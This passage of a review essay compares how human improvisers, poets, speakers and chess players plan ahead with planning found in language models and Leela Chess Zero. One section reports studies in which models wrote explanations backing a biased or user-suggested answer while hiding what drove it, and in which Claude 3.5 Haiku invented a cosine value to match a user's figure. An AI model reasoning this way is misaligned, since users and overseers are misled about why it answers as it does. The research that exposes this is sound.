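Rappers who improvise, or "freestyle", have no such pause. MC Kajo, who won his third Finnish championship in 2015, raps mostly in rhyming pairs of lines with the punchline second. He told Sykäri that he thinks up the next punchline while performing the current one, and that the line in between comes without conscious effort. In the 2015 final he rapped 36 lines in 90 seconds, or 2.5 seconds a line. If his account is right, he has an ending in mind roughly two lines, or five seconds, before he says it. The American rapper MC Supernatural has said that he thinks about the next three lines before he finishes the first.

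### Finding the rhyme on the way

Some performers start with only the first line's rhyme word in mind and look for the second rhyme word while saying the first line. Cretan improvisers told Sykäri that they do this when they have to answer very quickly. The second rhyme word may then suggest a message that they did not have in mind when they began.

Even this counts as planning by the model studies' standards, because the performer has the second rhyme word before starting the second line. None of these performers describes finding the rhyme only at the last word, as Gemma-2-2B seems to have done with "a crunchy habit". Skilled improvisers may rarely work that way, or they may not notice or prefer not to mention it when they do.

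Sykäri's transcripts fit the performers' accounts, because the strongest point usually comes in the last line. But a stanza would look the same if the performer had thought of a good ending late. Many Cretan singers also found it hard to explain how they make their lines, and Sykäri's explanation is that practice has made the process automatic. The interviews are therefore good evidence that people can hold an ending in mind for a whole stanza, but weaker evidence about which of two rhyme words a performer thought of first when both came to mind within a second.

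### Stock phrases that fit the metre

The classicist Milman Parry argued around 1930 that Homer's epics came from a tradition of composing during performance. The singers relied on formulas, groups of words regularly used to express one idea in one position in the metre. For example, Homer can end a line with "swift-footed Achilles" or "godlike Achilles". The first is two syllables longer in Greek, so the choice depends partly on how much of the line is left. In the 1930s Parry and his assistant Albert Lord recorded epic singers in Yugoslavia. In *The Singer of Tales* (1960), Lord describes how they also composed at speed, using formulas and familiar patterns in which they replaced a word or two. The singers often insisted that they repeated a song word for word, but recordings showed that they did not, which is another reason for caution about what performers say of their methods.

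A singer who uses a formula chooses several words at once, and so plans more words ahead without needing to know what follows the formula. But neither tradition requires rhyme, so Parry and Lord's work shows how singers fit words to a metre, not how they find rhymes. The two skills may be fairly separate. Sykäri mentions an epic singer who improvised a rhyming quatrain for the folklorist John Miles Foley, and whose neighbours said he had never done so before.

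In Crete, stock phrases do help with rhyme. Sifakis recited two mocking couplets whose second lines share a coarse pattern meaning "Y are as bad as X". The first says that the voters are as bad as the village president, and the second that the customers are as bad as the café owner. The first couplet opens with oranges filling a boat, and the second with tomatoes growing on dung. Sykäri explains that the boat (*vapóri*) is there to rhyme with the voters (*psifofóri*), and the tomatoes (*domátes*) to rhyme with the customers (*pelátes*). The improviser needs only a target and a rhyme for it, since the pattern supplies most of the second line and almost any image will do for the first.

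### Writing with time to revise

The psychologist and poet Keith Holyoak recorded how he wrote an 18-line poem, "The Sifter", and then had a language model write on the same theme (Holyoak, 2025, *Human versus artificial creativity*). His poem began with a television drama in which a dying prince searches the ashes of his mistakes for a little happiness. Within minutes Holyoak had the theme, the title and the words "Here at the end", but no rhymes. He finished the poem three and a half months later.

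For the longer stanzas he chose the rhyme scheme *abcbac*, partly because it let him write three lines before settling on any rhyme. He had "sifter" from the start and needed a rhyme for it. He rejected "drifter" as forced and too obvious, and later settled on the half-rhyme "laughter". In the first stanza he needed a rhyme for "rake" and found "flake" in a rhyming dictionary. It never snows where he lives, but the word led him to "last year's first snowflake", an image of something beautiful that cannot have survived. As with the Cretan singers, part of the content came from the search for a rhyme.

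The day after he finished, Holyoak gave the prince's words to GPT-5, then OpenAI's current model, and asked for a poem of 18 lines. It began writing after about 15 seconds and finished a few seconds later. The poem was mostly simple rhyming couplets, with pairs such as "away" and "stay". Two poetry experts who did not know which poem was which both identified the machine's and found it bland.

The contrast between months and seconds is less informative about planning than it looks. For three months, Holyoak barely worked on the wording because he could not decide on a form or on which memories to include. Once he decided, he finished the poem in a few days. His account is also a single case that relies on introspection and on notes he made just after finishing.

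To explain how GPT-5 rhymes, Holyoak relies on Lindsey and colleagues' findings about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those findings may not apply to GPT-5, since they did not hold for most of the open models Ma and Rui tested. GPT-5 can also write out hidden reasoning before it answers, so it may have written a draft during the 15-second wait, which would be explicit planning.

In *How do secondary school students write poetry?*, Groenendijk, Janssen and colleagues (2008) recorded the keystrokes of 19 sixteen-year-olds as each wrote two short poems. One student, writing about summer, typed "sunny, cosy", wrote the next line, and then went back and changed "cosy" to "warm". Judges tended to prefer poems by students who wrote a lot at the beginning and made larger revisions towards the end. Long pauses were associated with weaker poems, at least in some phases of writing. Neither task asked for rhyme, so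 the study does not show when writers settle on a rhyme word. Keystroke logs of rhymed poems could show this if some writers typed the last word of a line first, or rewrote the middle of a line and kept its end.

Other researchers asked ten expert poets and ten novices to think aloud while composing. The experts revised actively and the novices rarely did. This study is also of little help on rhyme, because it mainly compared revision and meaning.

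### Rappers in a brain scanner

Siyuan Liu, Allen Braun and colleagues (2012) scanned the brains of twelve rappers as they freestyled and as they performed memorized lyrics to the same music. All twelve had at least five years' experience, according to Hearing Review's *NIDCD study reveals characteristic brain patterns of rap musicians*. When they freestyled, activity rose in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, and fell in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is further to the side and helps regulate other areas. Braun told Scientific American's *Brain Scans of Rappers Shed Light on Creativity* that this looked like relaxed control that lets ideas come uncensored. Michael Eagle, one of the researchers and a rapper himself, said that even performers are not completely sure where their improvisations come from.

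This seems to conflict with how MC Kajo deliberately looks ahead, but the rappers in the scanner had no opponent to answer. Experienced Finnish freestylers told Sykäri that they can switch anticipation on for a battle and off when they want their thoughts to flow freely.

Jarrett (2012) notes in *Rapping in the brain scanner* that language areas were also more active during freestyling, probably because the rappers had to find rhyming words. Jarrett expects critics to object that the researchers infer what a brain area was doing from its role in other studies. A bigger problem for the question of planning is that a scan like this cannot show when someone chose a rhyme word. The scanner measures changes in blood flow that peak about five seconds after the brain activity that causes them, and by then a rapper at Kajo's speed has finished two more lines.

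Brain imaging may better separate composing from revising. In a study of poets that *Statistical Properties of Musical Creativity* summarizes, dorsolateral prefrontal activity fell while they composed, especially in experts, and returned while they revised. The same review reports the opposite in musicians improvising with a fixed set of notes, perhaps because they had to keep those notes in mind. It would be interesting to know whether a strict rhyme scheme has the same effect on rappers.

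### How the models compare

The human entries in this table rest mostly on the interviews and on Holyoak's account.

| | Improvisers | Poets on paper | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the end word is fixed | Often one or two lines ahead, sometimes a whole stanza | At any time, even after the rest of the line | At the line break in Haiku, but apparently only near the end of the line in most open models |
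| Several candidates at once | Unknown, though they practise with whole families of rhyming words | Unknown; Holyoak considered "drifter" and later "laughter" | "Rabbit" and "habit" together in Haiku |
| Revision | Can drop a planned ending but not a word already sung | Can change any word | Can drop a plan but not a word already written, unless they write a draft first |
| What shapes the middle of the line | The ending, the metre and stock phrases | The ending, the theme and later revision | The planned word in Haiku, mostly just the last few words in the open models |

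The closest human counterpart to a plan in a model's hidden activations is probably the line that Kajo says he produces without effort. Matas knows roughly how his ending goes and can report it, so it is more like a draft that a model writes out before answering, though he has to remember his ending while a model can reread its draft.

The tasks also differ in how the first line is chosen. An improviser often picks the second rhyme word first and then finds a first line to match, but in the model experiments the researchers supplied the first line. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model that writes a whole couplet chooses the end of its first line to suit a punchline it already represents internally.

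### An experiment that would match the model studies

A fair comparison would give people the same task as the models. For example, 24 experienced freestylers could each hear 40 first lines and immediately complete each couplet aloud. That would make 960 couplets, about as many as Hanna and Ameisen gave their models to complete. A second group with no practice in rhyming would do the same.

The researcher would use Maar and colleagues' regeneration test to find out whether the middle of the line prepares for the rhyme. New participants would see only the second lines, with the last word missing, and fill it in. They would also complete lines that the same speakers had produced on the same topics without having to rhyme. If participants produced more correct rhymes for the rhymed lines than for these comparison lines, that would be evidence of backward planning. The researcher could then repeat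 the test with the last two or three words removed, as in the test proposed for the Qwen-3 couplets.

To find out when speakers choose the end word, the researcher could play a suitable rhyme over headphones at different moments. After the carrot line, a speaker might hear "habit" before starting the second line, after its second word or after its fourth. This is the nearest practical equivalent to injecting "green" into Haiku at one token at a time. The researcher would compare how often the line ends in the played word with how often it ends in that word when nothing is played. On some trials the played word would not rhyme, to test whether speakers repeat whatever they hear, much as Gemma 2 2B began its lines with "around" when Jacopin injected that word.

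If "habit" changes the ending only when people hear it before they start the line, they choose the end word early, as Haiku does. If it has the same effect when they hear it after the fourth word, they choose late, like most of the open models. The interviews suggest that the freestylers will choose earlier than the beginners.

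## Planning the content of a whole answer

Planning a rhyme means choosing one word in advance. A whole answer also has a topic, a length and often a conclusion, and a speaker or a model could decide any of these before producing the first word. For a speaker, this means planning the message.

### How much of the message speakers settle first

Psychologists have two main accounts of how speakers form a message. *Scope of Message Planning* (Konopka, 2025) illustrates them with a picture of a thief stealing a painting. In the linear account, the speaker thinks of the thief, finds the word "thief", and only then thinks about the stealing and the painting. In the hierarchical account, the speaker first works out who is doing what to whom and then looks for the words.

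Eye movements support the hierarchical account, at least for a rough version of the message. In studies like Griffin and Bock's, people glance over the whole scene and usually take 400 to 600 milliseconds to settle their gaze on the character they will name first.

To find out how much detail the rough version contains, Konopka studied the last phrase of a sentence, which is the easiest part to leave until later. Fifty-one students described pictures of 64 events, such as a tailor cutting a dress. In half the pictures a second dress stood nearby, so the speaker had to say "the long dress" or "the dress with sleeves". English speakers can say "The tailor is cutting" without having thought about the sleeves.

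They started thinking about the dress much earlier than that. Between 200 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared, well over a second before they spoke, people looked at the tailor less when there were two dresses. They also looked at the tailor less when a single dress had sleeves that nobody needed to mention, so part of the effect is that detailed objects attract the eye. But when a long description was necessary, people looked at the tailor for longer if the dress was hard to name, apparently putting off the difficult part.

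Konopka concludes that the early message includes the dress and the need to distinguish it from another dress, but not yet the feature that distinguishes it. However, the instructions asked people to make the characters identifiable to a listener, so checking for a second dress was part of the task.

Speakers can also add content after they have begun. Sarah Brown-Schmidt and Agnieszka Konopka (2008) compared English, where the size word comes before the noun ("the small butterfly"), with Spanish, where it comes after ("la mariposa pequeña"). In an unscripted game with a partner, Spanish speakers added the size to their message later than English speakers did. In 2015 they reported that people can add to a message while talking and still speak fluently. Speakers therefore seem to need only a small part of a message planned before they start, even though they often have an outline of the whole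 event.

These studies concern single sentences, and the picture supplies the content. They say little about how people plan an answer several sentences long.

### Preparing a reply while listening

In conversation, the content of a reply depends on what the other person is saying, and the gap between speakers is often too short to prepare even one word. In *The Timing of Utterance Planning in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Barthel, Sauppe and colleagues (2016) tested whether people therefore start preparing before the other person has finished.

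Forty-eight German speakers played a game with a partner who was secretly working with the researchers. The partner listed the objects on her screen, and the participant then named any additional objects on their own screen. Most of the partner's lines were recordings, and the researchers left out eight people who noticed.

Some of the lists ended with a noun, as in "Ich habe eine Tür und ein Fahrrad" ("I have a door and a bicycle"). Others ended with a verb, "besorgt" ("gotten"), which lasted about 600 milliseconds and gave no further clue about what to name. The verb would not help people who waited for the end of the sentence before planning.

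People replied 92 milliseconds sooner when the sentence ended with a verb. With or without the verb, their eyes moved to the first object they would name about 400 milliseconds after the last noun began. An eye movement takes about 200 milliseconds to prepare, so they must have started preparing it almost as soon as they could recognise the noun. Their reply times did not reliably depend on whether the start of the sentence had indicated that a verb was coming.

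They gained only 92 milliseconds from a 600-millisecond verb, though, which suggests that planning is less efficient while someone else is talking. *Working Together*, a review of research on conversation, calls early planning surprising because listening and planning both take mental capacity. People do not always plan early. In an experiment by Matthias Sjerps and Antje Meyer (2015), participants knew from the first noun of a recording which row of pictures they would have to describe, but they began planning only near the end of the recording. Barthel and colleagues point out that this task was easy and repetitive and had no live partner, so participants had little to gain from starting early.

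Sara Bögels and colleagues (2015) used quiz questions, which people answer by recalling a fact. The clue "007" comes midway through "Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?" but at the end of "Which character from the famous movies is also called 007?" According to *Timing in Conversation*, people answered sooner when the clue came early. Their brain activity also changed about half a second after the clue, and this change was much smaller in people who only had to remember the question.

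Barthel, Meyer and Levinson (2017), in *Next Speakers Plan Their Turn Early and Speak after Turn-Final "Go-Signals"*, conclude that people prepare their replies early but wait to speak until there are signs that the other person is finishing. A reply can therefore be ready for a while before it affects what the person says, which makes it a clear case of planning ahead.

### Reading the next few tokens from one hidden state

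The last token of the prompt is a language model's equivalent of the moment before speaking. If the model has planned an answer, a researcher might be able to read something about it there. Much of this work builds on *Future Lens*, in which Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked a more modest question, how many upcoming tokens can be predicted from a single hidden state.

The researchers used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copied the hidden state at "in" into another run of GPT-J on text unrelated to New York, and checked whether the model still produced "New", "York" and "City". In the most successful version, they replaced the unrelated text with a prefix of ten artificial tokens, trained to bring out whatever the state contained.

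With this prefix, GPT-J correctly produced the token after the next one, such as "York", in more than 48% of cases. A simple table of which token most often follows each token was right in 20.1%. Middle layers gave the best results. Accuracy was 26% when GPT-J gave the next token a probability below 0.3, and 95% when that probability was above 0.9.

The 48% applies only to places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are easier than average. The method also supplies the true tokens in between, so the model is already given "New" when it has to produce "York". The hidden state clearly adds something, since the table is given "New" as well. But a span of up to three tokens beyond the next one mostly covers the rest of a word, a name or a phrase, and Pal and colleagues do not call it planning.

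### Reading a whole answer from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to predict properties of a model's entire answer before the model had written any of it. They gave the model thousands of prompts, saved its activations at the end of each prompt, and let it answer by always choosing the most likely token. They then trained small neural networks as probes to predict six properties of the answers from these activations.

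The last column of the table, which is not from their study, lists what a probe might use if the activations contained only information about the prompt.

| What the probe predicts | Prompts | Score from guessing | What the prompt may give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | Everyday questions and requests | No correlation | What kind of answer the question needs |
| Number of reasoning steps | Maths problems | No correlation | How complicated the problem is |
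| Which animal the model will introduce | First sentence of a children's story | 25% (four animals) | The setting of the story |
| Which option it will choose after a short explanation | Multiple-choice questions | 20% (five options) | Which option is right |
| Whether its answer will be correct | Medical and science questions | 50% | How hard the question is |
| Whether its verdict on a claim will be correct | True and false statements | 50% | How plausible the claim is |

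The probes beat guessing on all six properties in four families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For length and reasoning steps, predictions correlated strongly with the true values in models trained to follow instructions, and less strongly in versions without that training. The probes also worked on a different set of prompts for the same task, but less well. Within a family, larger models gave better results, up to 72 billion parameters.

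Dong and colleagues also applied the probes at later points in the answer. The probes predicted the animal and the correctness of an answer accurately at the start, less accurately in the middle, and more accurately again towards the end. The researchers think the model begins with an overview, then works token by token, and finally has enough context for the outcome to be clear. The rise at the end can be explained without a plan, because by then the text contains most of the clues.

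Dong and colleagues take the results as strong evidence that models plan part of their answer as soon as they have read the prompt. However, a probe can decode a property of the answer that the model hasn't planned, and guessing is a weak baseline. A probe trained on a different model's activations for the same prompts would be a stronger one. If Mistral's activations predicted the length of Llama's answers as well as Llama's own did, the probe would be detecting features of the question rather than Llama's plan for answering it.

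*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found a shortcut of this kind. It used probes to predict the length of a chain of thought from the hidden states at its start, and on most tasks the correlations were unstable and often low. They were high on Parity and Subsum, but in those tasks the number of steps grows with the length of the input, which a model can easily represent. The probes did poorly on Cycle, where the number of steps depends on the path between two points in a network of links. Dong and colleagues' probes may still have found a plan in ordinary maths problems, but the length of the problem is an obvious alternative explanation.

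### Testing the animal in the story

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added the missing causal test. They gave models the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the stories that led to one of the four most common animals, usually more than 600. A probe on Llama-3 8B reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7, much as in the original study. Two Qwen-3 models came close to 0.6, and the others stayed below 0.5.

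The researchers then paired prompts that led to different animals, such as a fox and an owl. They copied the activations at the last token of the owl prompt into the fox prompt, at every layer, and let the model continue. If those activations stored the choice of animal, the model should have written about an owl. In every model, the animal switched to the other prompt's in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases it did not change.

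Hanna and Ameisen add that many animals would have fit the sentences. In "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", the words before "fox" don't point to a fox in particular, so the model could have chosen the word just before writing it.

In this test, the information the probe read at the last token rarely decided the animal. The model may still have had a plan, because it could attend to the rest of the fox prompt, and the choice might depend on several tokens at once. But if the choice depends on information spread over the story's first sentence, that weakens the original claim, because it is hard to tell whether the model planned a fox or the story just made one likely.

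### Decoding the next paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the text of a whole paragraph from a language model's activations at the blank line before that paragraph. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. They define planning as the presence of decodable information about later text, and say that this definition does not specify the mechanism.

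They used two decoders. One inserts the activations into a second copy of the model, which is given no other text, and lets that copy write, much as in *Future Lens*. The other learns a linear map from the activations to a vector that a separate program, SONAR, turns back into text. They trained this map on the model's own answers to about a million writing requests, some 10 million paragraphs in all.

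The table compares the decoded paragraphs with the ones the model wrote. Similarity is a score that another model computes from the meaning of the two texts, with 1 for a perfect match. The last column gives the share of decoded paragraphs that a language model judged to be in the same field as the written ones, or a related field.

| Source of the decoded text | Similarity | Same or related field |
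|---|---|---|
| Model with no information | 0.20 | 4% |
| Activations copied into an empty context | 0.43 | 43% |
| Learned map to SONAR | 0.55 | 76% |
| Model with the full preceding text, writing again | 0.82 | 99% |

Pochinkov and colleagues also gave the model the opening tokens of the real paragraph. Five tokens produced a similarity of 0.50, so they describe the activations as equivalent to about five tokens of future text. This does not mean that the model plans five tokens ahead, because the opening words of a paragraph often name its subject. With 20 tokens, the model did about as well as with 100.

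Neither decoder recovered much detail. The text produced from the copied activations shared details and some supporting facts with the original paragraph in 15% of cases, and the text from the learned map did in 3%, compared with 79% when the model wrote the paragraph again. When the researchers tried to decode an outline of the whole answer from the end of the prompt, they mostly recovered the general subject.

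The subject is also the easiest part to predict without a plan, because paragraphs in one text usually share a topic. Activations that represent only the topic so far would therefore predict the next paragraph far better than an empty context does. A further experiment with Gemma 2 9B reduces this problem by changing the topic between paragraphs, for example from blockchain to Mayan architecture. Across 20 pairs of topics, text decoded just before the blank line between the paragraphs had a similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph. The similarity rose to 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it.

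The model therefore seems to prepare the new topic at the boundary, not while finishing the old one. Writers also pause more at such boundaries than inside sentences. The similarity is limited because a pausing writer may be deciding what to discuss next, while a model whose instructions specify both topics only has to look up the second.

### Which findings have causal support

Unlike a probe, a decoder that copies activations shows that the model itself can turn the copied state into the right kind of text. It does not show that the model relied on that state in the original run, where the model could also attend to all the earlier text. Pochinkov and colleagues leave open whether the model relied on such a state, as do Dong and colleagues for an answer's length, reasoning steps and correctness.

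The best causal evidence concerns short answers, such as the nouns and articles that Maar and colleagues changed by steering. But planning a one-noun answer is nearly the same as planning a single word, and the intermediate text was only a few tokens long.

Dong and colleagues' multiple-choice task would allow a longer test, because the model has to write an explanation before it chooses. A researcher could steer the activations at the end of the prompt from option B towards option D and see whether the model argues for D and then chooses it. The researcher would then give the explanation, without its final answer, to a fresh, unsteered copy of the model. If the copy chose D more often than it did after an explanation written without steering, the steering would have affected the argument as well as the conclusion. If the steered model still argued for B, the probe had probably detected which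 option looked right, not which one the model was going to defend.

### Explanations written to fit an answer

Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment, using a misleading prompt instead of steering. They gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of solved examples, and in one version they reordered the options so that the correct answer in every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even where it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step explanations that supported it without mentioning the pattern. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that newer models trained to reason at length also leave out such influences.

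Maar and colleagues count this as implicit planning over a long stretch of text. The model must have represented the suggested answer before writing the explanation that ends with it, which is forward planning. The steps in between depend on that answer, which is backward planning. A reader would expect the reverse from a chain of thought, with the steps producing the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, in a prompt where the user mentioned having got 4. Haiku could not compute the cosine, but it wrote that the value was 0.8, which gives exactly 4 when multiplied by five. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backward to 0.8 from the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by five.

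Haiku's goal was in the prompt, so the model did not need to hold a hidden plan. It could look back at the 4, just as most open models look back at a rhyme word. Turpin and colleagues' examples are more interesting because no sentence in the prompt gives (A) as the answer to the new question, so the model has to infer it.

Their results have another possible explanation. The pattern might make each step of the reasoning slightly more favourable to (A), without an early commitment to it, and the conclusion would then follow from the text. Changing the prompt shows that the bias affects both the explanation and the answer, but it doesn't show when the model settled on the answer. A researcher could test this by removing the biased examples after the model has written one, two or three steps, and seeing from which point the model still arrives at (A).

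### Checking words against a message

Speakers get the content of their words from the message, and they can also check the words against it, as Levelt's speaker did when replacing "vertical" with "horizontal". They can also decide that a correct and fluent sentence was not what they meant.

Most of the evidence from models bears only on whether something plays the first role, but one result hints at a limit on the second. Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate the length of their own answers in tokens. The estimates of models without instruction training had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most instruction-trained models did only slightly better. Probes could predict the length fairly well, so the models could not report information that the probes could read. This is weak evidence that the models lack anything like a message, because most people could say what their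 next answer will be about, but few could say how many words it will contain.

A better test would use a choice that the prompt leaves open. Suppose a model is about to recommend Lisbon for a weekend trip, and Porto would be just as suitable. A researcher lets it write the first sentences, replaces "Lisbon" with "Porto", and lets it continue. A person who meant Lisbon and heard themselves say "Porto" would correct it. If the model returns to Lisbon, the researcher could steer its early activations towards Porto and repeat the test. If the correction then disappears, the model would be using those early activations as a standard for what it writes. If the model continues about Porto in the first test, the text has replaced any plan it had.

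## Looking ahead in chess

Testing whether a language model has planned its answer is hard, partly because many answers would be acceptable. If a model could equally well recommend Lisbon or Porto, researchers have no independent way to know which one to look for in its early activations. In chess, however, some positions have only one winning move, and a computer can work out the moves that follow it. Researchers can then look for the third move in that sequence inside a network that is still choosing the first.

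Players usually count two turns, one by each side, as one move. Researchers who study chess networks count each turn separately, so the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's follow-up. Psychologists call a single turn a "ply", and depths below are in plies.

### A network trained on the results of search

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. It combines a neural network with tree search, which tries out sequences of moves and evaluates the resulting positions. Research on learned look-ahead mostly studies the policy network without the search. This network takes in a board position and gives every legal move a probability in a single forward pass.

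The policy network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It has one position for each of the 64 squares, where a language model has one for each token. Every square can attend to every other, whereas a position in a language model can attend only to earlier ones. The score for a move depends on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. A chess program that used such a network without search reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, which is far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

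Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how Leela learns. The engine plays against itself, and before each move the tree search explores possible continuations, guided by the current network. It visits promising moves more often. Suppose it makes 800 visits, of which 600 start with a knight move, 150 with a queen move and 50 with a pawn move. The training target for that position is then 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. Training adjusts the network's probabilities $\pi(m)$ to minimise

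$$-\sum_m \frac{N(m)}{N} \log \pi(m)$$

where $N(m)$ is the number of visits to move $m$ and $N$ is the total. The network also learns to predict who will win the game.

Leela's policy network learns to immediately produce the answer that a search found by looking ahead. In basic training, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text, which contains the results of the writer's thinking but not a score for each alternative. Leela's training rewards look-ahead much more directly, so Leela is a favourable case for finding it.

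### Finding the third move inside the network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line of at least three moves. To find positions that a player could not solve by rules of thumb, they discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. They also discarded puzzles that Leela got wrong and those in which the opponent's reply was not fairly obvious, which left about 22,500.

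In one example, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

For activation patching, the researchers needed a second, "corrupted" version of each position. They generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that lowered Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly changed the small network's probability for it. Of these, they chose the one that changed the small network's probabilities least. The two boards therefore differed in a way that mattered a great deal but that a weak player would miss.

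They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing the activations at one square and one layer with those from the corrupted position. In the early layers, this had the most effect at the square where the boards differed. In the late layers, it had the most effect at the square where the first move lands, as expected, because the network's answer is read from there. In the middle layers, it had the most effect at the square where the *third* move lands. Replacing the activations there at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

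One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry this information to where the network uses it. In 29.8% of puzzles, its strongest connection brought information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The researchers set this one connection, out of roughly 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of puzzles, the log odds then fell by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

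Other heads appear to compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads that attend along the paths of a knight, bishop or rook. When the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from reading the square where the rook would land, except for the link to its starting square. This lowered the log odds of the first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

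A probe given the first move's square identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The 92% depends on the choice of puzzles, which all had a forced line that Leela solved, so the causal results are stronger evidence of look-ahead.

This is close to backward planning in language models. A representation of a later move helps to cause the earlier move that prepares for it, as "accountant" helps to cause "an". Forward planning in the language-model sense does not arise, because the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues used takes only the current board as input. After the opponent replies, it works out the rook move again from the new position, with nothing stored. Its representation of the third move can therefore cause the third move only by way of the first.

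The averages also make the evidence look more general than it is. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent captures on the square where the first piece landed, usually because the player has sacrificed something. This happens in 47% of the original puzzles. Most effects were weaker when the first two moves went to different squares, and in those puzzles the single connection in layer 12 mattered less than the rest of its attention head. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares different lines.

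### Longer lines and a second option

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used patching and probes to study longer lines, up to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's square affected the first move in most kinds of puzzle, though by very different amounts. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe found that square only slightly more often than a probe on an untrained network did. Seven moves therefore seems to be near the limit of this network's look-ahead.

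The effect of a later move depended on which squares the moves landed on. The fifth move had a strong effect when the third and fourth moves landed on one square and the fifth on another, as in an exchange followed by a new threat. It had almost no effect when the fourth and fifth moves landed on the same square. Cruz found the same ordering for the third move, and the layer-12 head responded to similar patterns at different distances. This suggests a reusable mechanism, but it could also mean that the network recognises a few common tactical patterns wherever they occur in the line. Cruz says he cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching with his methods.

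To test whether Leela considers alternative lines, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, and in which the next two moves of each line were fairly clear. Only about 600 of some four million puzzles qualified. Patching the first square of one line unsurprisingly made the other line's first move more likely. Patching the third square often had the same effect. If information about where one line leads affects whether Leela chooses the other, the network is considering at least two continuations. The groups of puzzles were small, from 36 to 111 in the results that Cruz plots, and considering two lines is much narrower than a chess engine's search.

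### Solutions that the last layers discard

Sandmann and colleagues asked whether Leela's move always follows from its look-ahead. They adapted a technique called the logit lens, which applies a network's output stage to an earlier layer to see what the network would have answered had it stopped there. Leela plays much worse when stopped early. In a tournament between versions stopped at different layers, its estimated Elo rating (the usual scale of chess strength) was 1082 after layer 10 and 2268 after the final layer.

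In some puzzles, though, an earlier layer preferred the winning move and the final output did not. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% involved a sacrifice and nearly half ended in checkmate. In 68%, the network chose a quiet move, one without an immediate threat or capture, over the winning one.

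The network seems to have looked ahead even in the puzzles it failed to solve. When the researchers repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles, they found much the same results as in solved ones. The third move's square affected the probability of the winning move, the same connection in layer 12 mattered, and a probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, the network's estimated chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

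Sandmann and colleagues propose that a learned preference for safety overrides the solution. Using an older chess program's measures of king safety and threats, they found that the middle layers favour aggressive moves and the late layers increasingly favour safe ones. They then steered the activations just before the last layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new mistakes.

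This is good evidence that a preference for safety affects the choice, but weaker evidence that the steering released a solution the network had already worked out. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, so almost any push towards aggression should help. With steering, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that *no* layer had solved. Similarly, a middle layer that favours checks and captures will sometimes pick a winning sacrifice without having computed what follows. Cutting the layer-12 connection only partly addresses this worry. Among puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer, the cut removed that move from first place in 29.9%. In the rest, the move may depend on other heads or on simpler preferences.

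The mistakes do not come from the training target. On the forgotten puzzles, the search that produces this target gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move on average. Positions like these are probably rare in Leela's games against itself, where cautious play usually works. The last layer also improves the engine's play on puzzles that the network solves.

These results suggest that look-ahead is one influence on the moves of Leela's policy network, alongside general preferences that sometimes override it. A program that searched in the ordinary sense would follow several lines, evaluate the final positions and play the best line, so it would not find a checkmate and then play a quieter move. Jenner and colleagues claimed only that look-ahead exists and matters in some positions, which is consistent with these results. The results do contradict the stronger claim that the network's moves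 are the outcome of an internal search.

### Masters, amateurs and the first good idea

Psychologists have argued about the same two ingredients in human players since the 1940s. In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, a study first published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist de Groot (1978) asked why masters find good moves that weaker players overlook. He had players think aloud while choosing a move. Grandmasters noticed the good moves sooner than good amateurs, but they did not look clearly further ahead or examine more positions, and they rarely considered more than 100 continuations.

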